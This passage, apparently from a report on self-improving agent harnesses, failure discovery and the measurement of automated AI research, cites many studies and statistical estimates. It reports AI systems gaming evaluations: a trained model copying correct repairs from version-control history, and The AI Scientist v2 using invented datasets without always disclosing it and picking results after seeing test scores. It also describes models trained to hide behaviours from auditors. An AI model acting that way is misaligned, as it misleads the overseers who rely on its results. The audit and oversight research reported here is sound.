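The next round's tests reveal regressions among the 89 tasks, but finding them this way uses up a round. The tests don't cover tasks outside the benchmark, where a forecast might be the only warning.

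### Testing the records themselves

To find the source of the improvement, Lin and colleagues added parts of the final harness separately to the starting harness. The long-term memory alone raised the score to 75.3%, the tools to 73.0% and the middleware to 71.9%, while the new instructions lowered it to 67.4%. This comparison shows which of the loop's products were useful, but Lin and colleagues didn't run the loop without the Debugger's reports, the separate files or the forecasts. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that observability caused the gain. The same model might have done as well with only the scores and the code.

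Wang and colleagues later got a less favourable result when they rebuilt the method with smaller Qwen models and used separate tasks for improving the harness, choosing a version and measuring the result. After six rounds, the method scored 33.95% on the final tasks, the same as the starting harness. Across 18 runs of this and other methods, only one in ten of the tasks that the improver predicted it would fix passed in the next training run. The edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that held up on a second run. This shows that the three kinds of observability don't guarantee progress, though it isn't a direct replication because the models and tasks were different.

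Wang and colleagues then added their own tools for diagnosing failures and testing draft edits, and the score rose to 37.96%. It was 35.80% without the diagnostic reports and the record of which faults had returned, and 37.65% with those but without the tools for testing drafts. Each figure comes from a single search and has a standard error of one to just over two points, so the differences may be noise. The testing tools rejected all nine drafts the improver tried, so it stopped using them after the second round. This may explain why removing them made so little difference.

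Other researchers have directly tested the effect of withholding records. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve a harness for classifying text, either with only the code and scores of earlier attempts or with the full traces as well. HarnessFix replaced its detailed diagnosis of failures with summaries of the traces, then tested the repaired agent on research questions from the GAIA benchmark. In a test on web research, *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) removed traces of individual functions, along with the guidance and limits on edits that depended on them. In *AReaL-TIK* (2026), an agent sped up GPU code with or without detailed measurements of where the time went.

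| Study | Measure | With the records | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Median accuracy | 50.0% | 34.6% |
| Chen and colleagues (HarnessFix) | Tasks completed | 61.7% | 51.1% |
| *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* | Tasks completed | 36% | 18% |
| *AReaL-TIK* | Speed-up | 2.52 times | About 2.45 times |

The first result is the cleanest evidence that detailed records can improve a loop's results. The third is weaker because the experiment ran each version only once on 50 tasks and removed several things at once. In the last case, the records hardly affected the outcome, but without them the agent used 13.6 million tokens instead of 7 million. The agent may have needed fewer records because it was trying to improve running time, which can be measured precisely. By contrast, a research task can fail for many reasons, and its score doesn't show which one was responsible.

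The form of the records also matters. When Lee and colleagues gave the agent model-written summaries instead of the traces, median accuracy was 34.9%, almost the same as with no traces. This result points to a possible weakness in Agentic Harness Engineering, which instructs its Evolve Agent to rely on the Debugger's reports and read the original traces only rarely.

But some processing helps. Chen and colleagues had people label which step caused each of 80 attempts to fail. Working from the raw trace, their system identified the right step 55% of the time. It reached 85% when the trace also showed how information passed between steps, why the harness moved from one step to the next, and which code was involved. Unlike a summary, this version keeps the original messages, so a detail that seems unimportant at first is still there when someone needs it.

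### A high score with a fault behind it

Records can also reveal a fault that raises the score. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that directs the training of other models. The agent studies each training run, proposes the next and writes new diagnostic programs when the existing ones can't explain a result. People approve the training runs and confirm which versions to keep.

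In one project, the agent was training a model to repair software. An early version passed the hidden tests in 48.80% of attempts, compared with 30.19% before training. Inspecting the model's actions revealed that it had used version-control commands to look up the correct repairs in each codebase's history. With that history removed, the score was 31.04%, so almost all of the apparent gain had come from copying.

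The opposite error occurred when the agent trained a model on programming contests. Many answers that scored zero had been cut off or were in the wrong format, but the score made them look like programming failures. The agent corrected the output format before changing how training rewarded answers.

On software repair, EvoTrainer eventually reached 38.16%, compared with 33.77% for a training method tuned by people. An early series of versions, chosen mainly by score, had levelled off at 33.33%, and Chen and colleagues credit the later progress to richer diagnostics. But the later versions came from the same run and built on the earlier ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the diagnostics.

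The copied repairs are stronger evidence for the value of records, because the trace contained the commands while the score was misleading. A jump of almost 19 points is also a good reason to inspect a trace. If copying had added only one point, the trace would have contained the same commands, but probably nobody would have looked for them.

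## Finding failures that nobody has listed

A record of a failure helps only if someone looks at it and sees what is wrong. Finding an unlisted failure takes five steps: the failure has to occur, it has to leave a trace, and someone has to notice the trace, recognise it as a failure and work out the cause. If each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of failures would make it through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

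### Where discovery breaks down

A failure may never occur during testing. If the test suite contains only American invoices, the invoice agent has no British dates to misread. Even tests that resemble real use may be too few to trigger a rare failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while AI models in use answer billions a day. If a failure happens once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of triggering it, but a billion queries would trigger it about a thousand times.

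A failure may leave no trace. Techniques that detect log tampering can't reveal such a failure, because they protect only what the software wrote down. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) measured ordinary losses by replaying agents' sessions on a test rig and shutting down the log-forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in none of the rig's three records.

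Even if a failure leaves a trace, it may be missed because nobody looks in the right place. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained particular behaviours into models, then had an AI agent search for them. One optional tool made a model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which can reveal behaviours that stay hidden in conversation. In two-thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the agent never used it.

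An investigator can also see the evidence and misread it. One of the models became increasingly excitable as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this directly, but mistook the behaviour for flattery. Sometimes there is no clear standard to judge by, so a reviewer could understand a program perfectly and still have no grounds to object. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had AI models review 110 faulty programs. Three families of models missed the faults in 57 of the programs on every reading. For 44 of those 57, two model raters judged that the written specification didn't settle what the program should have done.

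The last step is to find the cause. The date fault causes a reminder to be sent thirty days early, but the code that sends reminders works correctly, so changing that code would leave the fault in place.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Nobody can list the failures they have missed, but three statistical methods can put a limit on their rate or estimate their number.

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

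$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

If 3,000 runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because at any higher rate a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. That limit still allows up to a thousand failures in a million runs, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

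A "clean" run is one in which the evaluator found nothing wrong. If the evaluator catches only 30% of failures, the limit rises to about 0.33%. If it can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, clean runs put no limit on that failure's rate. Repeating the same inputs can also raise the limit. If the 3,000 runs are 100 invoices processed 30 times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the invoice, they provide only as much information as 100 runs, and the limit is about 3%.

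Good–Turing estimation applies when testing has already turned up various kinds of failure. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, published it in 1953. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains, the chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the next run has about a 1.2% chance of showing a new kind:

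$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{12}{1000} = 1.2\%$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appeared once and $n$ is the number of runs. If we pick one of the 1,000 runs at random, the chance that it shows a kind missing from the other 999 is exactly 12 in 1,000. The next run has about the same chance of showing a kind not yet seen. The method assumes that runs are independent draws from an unchanging mix of tasks and that each run shows one kind of outcome, with ordinary success counting as a kind.

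The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds of failure remain or how serious they are. The 1.2% could come from one fairly common failure that testing happened to miss, or from a thousand failures that each occur about once in 83,000 runs. Testers who have seen no errors can still use the method if they sort runs by another feature, such as which parts of the program each run used. An error would then count as a new kind of run, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes an error.

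Capture–recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch and see how many turn up in a second catch. As *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes, software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. Suppose that two auditors work independently and find 40 and 30 faults, with 20 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults. If that auditor finds half of all faults, and half comes to 30, there must be 60 in all:

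$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each auditor found and $m$ is the overlap. Together the auditors found 50 different faults, so about 10 remain. But if they share blind spots, they tend to find the same faults, and the estimate falls:

| | 20 faults in common | 28 faults in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different faults found | 50 | 42 |
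| Estimated total | 60 | About 43 |
| Estimated unseen | 10 | About 1 |

If the system has 60 faults, the auditors in the right-hand column have missed 18, even though the estimate makes them look almost finished. The estimate is also too low when some faults are easier to find than others, even if the auditors share no training. False findings make the estimate too high, because two auditors rarely report the same one. If ten of the first auditor's 40 findings weren't real faults and the second auditor reported none of those ten, removing them would lower the estimate from 60 to 45.

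Results from Dong can be used to check the formula against a known total. In a test on data files with 140 planted faults, an automatic checker based on the data's documentation flagged 92 of the faults and a model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so 45 were flagged by both. From these counts, the formula gives an estimate of about 133 faults, close to the true 140. The two auditors work very differently, which makes an accurate estimate more likely.

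Theodoro tested what happens when records fail together. The study's rig had two logs, and the interruptions hit both at once. An estimate based on the logs' overlap gave a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. On average, the estimate was 54 actions too low in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Adding a third record, which captured the final state of the environment and didn't depend on the interrupted programs, raised the number of runs in which the interval contained the true number to 269. In simulations with other kinds of dependence, the estimate failed without becoming visibly less certain. Engineers therefore have to look at how a system is built to judge whether its records are independent.

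### When the system keeps changing

A self-improving system breaks the assumptions behind all three methods. A record of 3,000 runs without a failure applies only to the version that produced it, and if the improver edits the system every few hundred runs, no version reaches 3,000. In the Agentic Harness Engineering experiment, each round had 178 attempts. Even if all of them had been independent and had passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 1.7%.

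A new tool is a problem for Good–Turing estimation because it can introduce kinds of failure that earlier runs could not have shown. *STADS* (2018) describes a related problem with software-testing programs that choose their next inputs based on what they have just found. These programs can make sudden surges of discoveries, so the estimate needs a correction.

Capture–recapture assumes that no faults appear or disappear between audits. Suppose the firm repairs 20 of the first auditor's 40 faults before the second auditor starts. The second auditor would now probably find about 20 faults, 10 of them in common with the first, and the formula would give an estimate of 80, although the system started with 60 faults and has 40 left.

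Repair also changes which faults remain. If the evaluator can detect 40 of the 60 faults and the improver repairs all 40, every later run will look clean, but the 20 faults the evaluator can't detect will remain. The runs would look just as clean if 200 such faults remained. The firm needs a different evaluator to find them, because more runs with the old one won't detect them.

The firm could also freeze each version long enough to test it properly. Waiting allows broader validation but delays the benefit of an improvement, as Zhou and colleagues note in their survey of coding agents, so a laboratory in a hurry will be tempted to shorten the wait.

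### Forecasting rare behaviour

A model that answers a query safely in every test might still have one chance in 10,000 of giving a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that a query will produce a certain behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. This gives them more information from a small number of queries.

They then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest query in 100 has a one in a million chance ($10^{-6}$) of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). In their model, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries:

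| Queries | Chance for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7% |

They fit this curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

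The method can extend a small test to many more queries, but someone has to name the behaviour first, so it can't search for a failure that nobody has listed. The later queries must also resemble those in the test, and a successor may respond differently to the same queries. *PosteriorBench* (2026) covers the related task of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour so that researchers can study it before release. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by sampling and then trains the model on them. Generating these examples also requires a description of the behaviour.

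### Hidden faults in automated research

AI systems that do research can make methodological errors that don't show in the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four types of these errors in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that plan experiments, run them and write them up. They invented a task involving sequences of coloured shapes, so that the answers could not be in either system's training data.

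In the first test, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmark datasets, whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of runs. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, up from 18% without the scores.

To detect leakage of test data into training, the researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong. Even a perfect method would score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest leakage. Neither system had leaked test data into training, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, and the code showed that it had used smaller or invented datasets. The system's papers didn't always disclose this. The test exposed a failure it wasn't designed to find because the researchers knew which results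 were impossible.

To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 a choice of two equally valid scores. They found no sign that either system picked the score that made its results look better. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the instructions, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported measures of its own instead.

The clearest fault was selecting results after seeing the test scores. The researchers gave each system five completed experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose this experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

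Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI model could detect these faults. For each type, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and gave the model each project's paper, either alone or with the logs and code.

| Accuracy in detecting | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
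| Selection after testing | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code raised the share of faults it caught from 47% to 78%. Its F1 score, which also accounts for how many of its alarms were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. It still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. Half of the test projects had faults; if only one in 20 did, about seven in eight of its alarms would be false.

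The test was also easier than finding an unlisted failure. The model received a description of each fault and rules for detecting it. Some faults were rare, so the researchers inserted examples by hand, and for leaked data they also altered the logs to match. The records were therefore certain to contain evidence of the inserted faults.

### From a failed task to the step that caused it

Once an agent has visibly failed, an improver needs to know which part to repair. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failures by teams of AI agents. The paper tested three ways of using a model to find the responsible agent and step: showing the model the whole log at once, going through the log step by step, and repeatedly asking which half of the remaining log contained the error.

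The benchmark's logs contain only what the agents wrote, without the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the benchmark's failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark with full traces of 220 failures, and removed parts of the traces to see how much those parts mattered.

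| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace, with the option to rerun parts of the task | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Records help greatly and directly here, but even with full traces the method picked the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time. It also had the correct answer to each task, and without that answer its accuracy on steps fell to 26.1%. The tests included older models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. The human experts who labelled the steps also disagreed at first in a fair number of cases.

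*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to separate the causes of a failure from its symptoms. The method starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the information that each step used. It also looks for agents stuck repeating themselves. A model then judges, without rerunning the task, whether correcting each of up to four suspected causes would have prevented the failure. On Who&When, the method finds the right step in 32.8% of the failures from a hand-built system and 50.0% of those from automatically assembled teams, compared with 4.2% and 19.1% for choosing at random.

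Which step counts as the cause of a failure depends partly on the definition. Liao and colleagues choose the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In TraceElephant, if a later agent was supposed to check for the error and missed it, the checking step counts as the cause. In the invoice example, the first rule selects the misread date and the second selects the missing check. Repairing the date reader fixes this fault, while repairing the check might also catch faults that nobody has listed yet.

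### AI agents as auditors

An auditing agent has a harder job because it starts without a failed task. Sheshadri and colleagues tested such agents on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russian interests in policy discussions or praising only the work of Anthropic's researchers. Additional training had made the models less likely to confess. The investigating agent, a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), could question each model and then make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

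It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many different texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviours. For the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the strongest training against confessing, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools.

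More evidence sometimes made the agent worse. Without extra tools, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With transcripts from another auditing program, it found the concern in only 37, because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own. A stronger investigator might use the tools better. But this agent knew that every model was hiding something, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

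Repeated readings of the same work help less than they would if each were independent. In Dong's study of short programs, a single reading by a model from a different company than the program's author caught 10.7% of faulty programs. Eight readings caught 30.0%, rather than the roughly 60% expected from independent readings, because the model tended to miss the same faults each time. They also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. Twenty readings by three families of models caught 48.2% of faulty programs but flagged 36.0% of correct ones. All of the faulty programs had already passed a set of visible tests, so those with easier faults had been excluded.

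### Will AI reviewers find more than people do?

Anthropic has evidence from its own software that AI models can find failures nobody has listed. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it takes effect. Anthropic examined past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs that caused them before those bugs reached users.

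The result is encouraging because those bugs had got past skilled engineers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures the value of a second reviewer as the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches:

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{both miss})}{P(\text{first misses})}$$

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, 9% of faults get past both, so the second catches 70% of what the first missed. If they tend to miss the same faults and 24% get past both, the second catches only 20% of what the first missed. Anthropic's figure of a third is this same share, measured for one group of bugs.

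That group contains only bugs that someone eventually noticed. A bug that gave users slightly wrong results might never have led to an incident, and the reviewer's success on such bugs could be higher or lower. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own test, which used 40 past changes that had introduced security flaws. Bug bounties, penetration tests and staff reports had uncovered those flaws, and each source tends to find certain types.

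A retrospective analysis also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer that objected to every change would have flagged every past bug. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate with its result, and a busy engineer might not have believed the warnings at the time.

Anthropic attributes the code in the retrospective analysis to its engineers, but Claude now writes most of the company's code, so a Claude reviewer mostly reads Claude's work. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which Claude also audited instructions it had written for agents, concludes that a final audit with no findings showed only that the work was consistent from Claude's point of view.

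Direct evidence that models overlook their own family's mistakes is suggestive but mixed. When Dong replaced the outside reviewer with a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the programs, the share of faulty programs caught fell by 26 percentage points. But the stronger model also flagged far fewer correct programs, and when any criticism counted as a catch, it caught more faults than the outside reviewer. It may have detected the faults but rated them too minor to block the programs. On scientific code, the model that wrote the code had a catch rate 47 percentage points lower than the outside reviewer's, though it also flagged correct code less often.

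The realistic alternative to AI review is often no careful review at all. Anthropic describes human code review as a bottleneck, and an AI reviewer can read every change. In another project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws within weeks, and repairing them became harder than finding them. AI reviewers are therefore likely to find more faults in total than people do. But a security flaw is a familiar type of fault, and a reviewer can often prove that one exists by exploiting it, so this success is weaker evidence that AI reviewers can find failures nobody has thought to define.

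Shared blind spots matter most when a company uses a clean review as evidence that few faults remain. The remedy is to add reviewers that miss different faults. In Dong's tests on scientific reports, a simple program checked whether each number matched its source. It flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their records, but none of the 25 in which the report, results and log contained the same wrong figure. A model flagged 23 of those 25.

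## How much AI research is automated, and how well it can be measured

These shared blind spots matter more when agents do more of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sorts work by how much the worker has to decide. A junior engineer gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. The most senior staff choose the problem, such as what a team should build next quarter. At Anthropic, Claude now does most of the specified work and chooses the method in a growing share of cases, but people still choose nearly all the problems. The evidence of how well work was done gets weaker as the worker decides more, because anyone can check a repaired button, but it may take years to learn whether a problem was a good choice.

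### Specified tasks

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and the remainder includes code that other programs generated. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they count scripts and experimental code.

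The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because a line count doesn't measure quality. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

Public tests show a similar rise. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. METR measures task length by how long a person would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near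 the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

### Choosing a method

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges success by whether the session met the user's goal without correction. Even the engineer isn't sure what the answer to these tasks looks like, so the judge may sometimes accept an answer that is only plausible.

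A research project from April 2026 has a firmer measure. Agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. Their score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{P - P_{\text{floor}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{floor}}}$$

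Here $P$ is the strong model's performance when the weak one supervises it, $P_{\text{floor}}$ is the weak model's own performance, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

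The agents worked about ten times as many hours in total as the two people, who worked forty hours each, so the result doesn't show that an agent beats a researcher hour for hour. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a single number to improve, and Lambert expects agents to do well under that condition. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, at a cost of about $22 an hour.

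### Choosing what to do next

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 points in real sessions from early 2026 where one of its researchers took a direction that proved to be a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

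The researcher had made a poor choice every time, so ordinary good sense could win many of these comparisons. As a check on the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that researchers go astray in a share $q$ of such decisions and choose well in the rest. A model with these success rates would have the better idea with probability

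$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

which is above one half only if $q$ is above 68%. Researchers who went astray that often would finish very little, so Anthropic's staff probably still choose better than Claude in most cases. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments, though with 129 of them each figure has a standard error of about four points.

Anthropic thinks AI could greatly speed up research without acquiring good judgement, because people could spend nearly all their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. It also suspects that research taste is just another skill that models will fail at for a while and then learn.

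METR has begun to test that skill directly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in its original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results on judgement. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on evaluation design, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends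 on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI has published its own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which uses the abbreviation RSI, for recursive self-improvement, without explaining it (Willison, 2026). According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about what that gap means, but it suggests that a time horizon measured on easily checked tasks will overstate how much of a laboratory's ordinary work a model can take over.

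### From more code to more research

Even a complete list of automated tasks wouldn't show how much AI speeds up research. In METR's experiment in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In February 2026 METR judged that developers had probably become faster with AI since then, but a new round of the experiment gave only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

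Surveys are an easier way to estimate how much AI speeds up research. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR, which published its own survey in May 2026, considers such evidence useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately.

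Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work from the code instead. Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Kwa presents this as a personal view with which others at METR disagree. A simple economic model shows the kind of reasoning involved. Let research output be

$$R = C^{s}N^{1-s}$$

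where $C$ is coding, $N$ is everything else a researcher does, and $s$ is the share of working time that goes to coding. In this model that share stays the same when coding gets faster, so eight times as much code raises output by a factor of $8^{s}$. The table also shows what happens if only half of the new volume is worth as much as the old code.

| Share of time spent coding | All eightfold code counts | Only fourfold counts |
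|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| One third | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| One half | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Two thirds | 4.0 times | 2.5 times |

The eightfold rise in code output is hard to explain if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs frames and wheels. Extra code would then be useless without extra thinking. If researchers spent half their time on other work and coding became instantaneous, they could at most double the other work, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. This point comes from the discussion of Kwa's argument on the forum LessWrong.

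A better objection is that much of the additional code may go into ideas that turn out not to be good. One reply describes testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often, with the others now getting as far as working code because code is easier to write. An engineer in that position may merge eight times as many lines but deliver much less than eight times the value. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption of equal quality, which Anthropic itself doubts.

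### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outside group with access to a company's records can study the pace of progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a small team at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

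The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR's overall estimate is about twice the old rate for well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

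Unreleased models also affect the result. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could support the reading that there was a single jump when Mythos was released, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out that reading, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't repeat this part of the analysis with public scores.

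The index may also miss whole kinds of work. Epoch AI found that the industry-wide acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and training by trial and error works well. Epoch AI found no speed-up on one test that such training had not focused on, but it had too little data to rule one out.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

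In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have gotten the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody attributes that jump to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. A delayed benefit from reasoning training would explain why the two jumps are about the same size, and why the pace of the best models overall has not quadrupled. It fits METR's view of how the acceleration began, but it doesn't explain the internal evidence that AI keeps the pace high now, which METR couldn't publish.

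Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI has helped but thinks METR gives it too much credit. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for the final training runs, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

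$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $K$ is computing power for experiments. If both grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. How much Anthropic's experimental computing actually grew is the missing fact, and this argument infers it from the company's incentives. There is also a question of what to count. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is an indirect cause of the whole gain.

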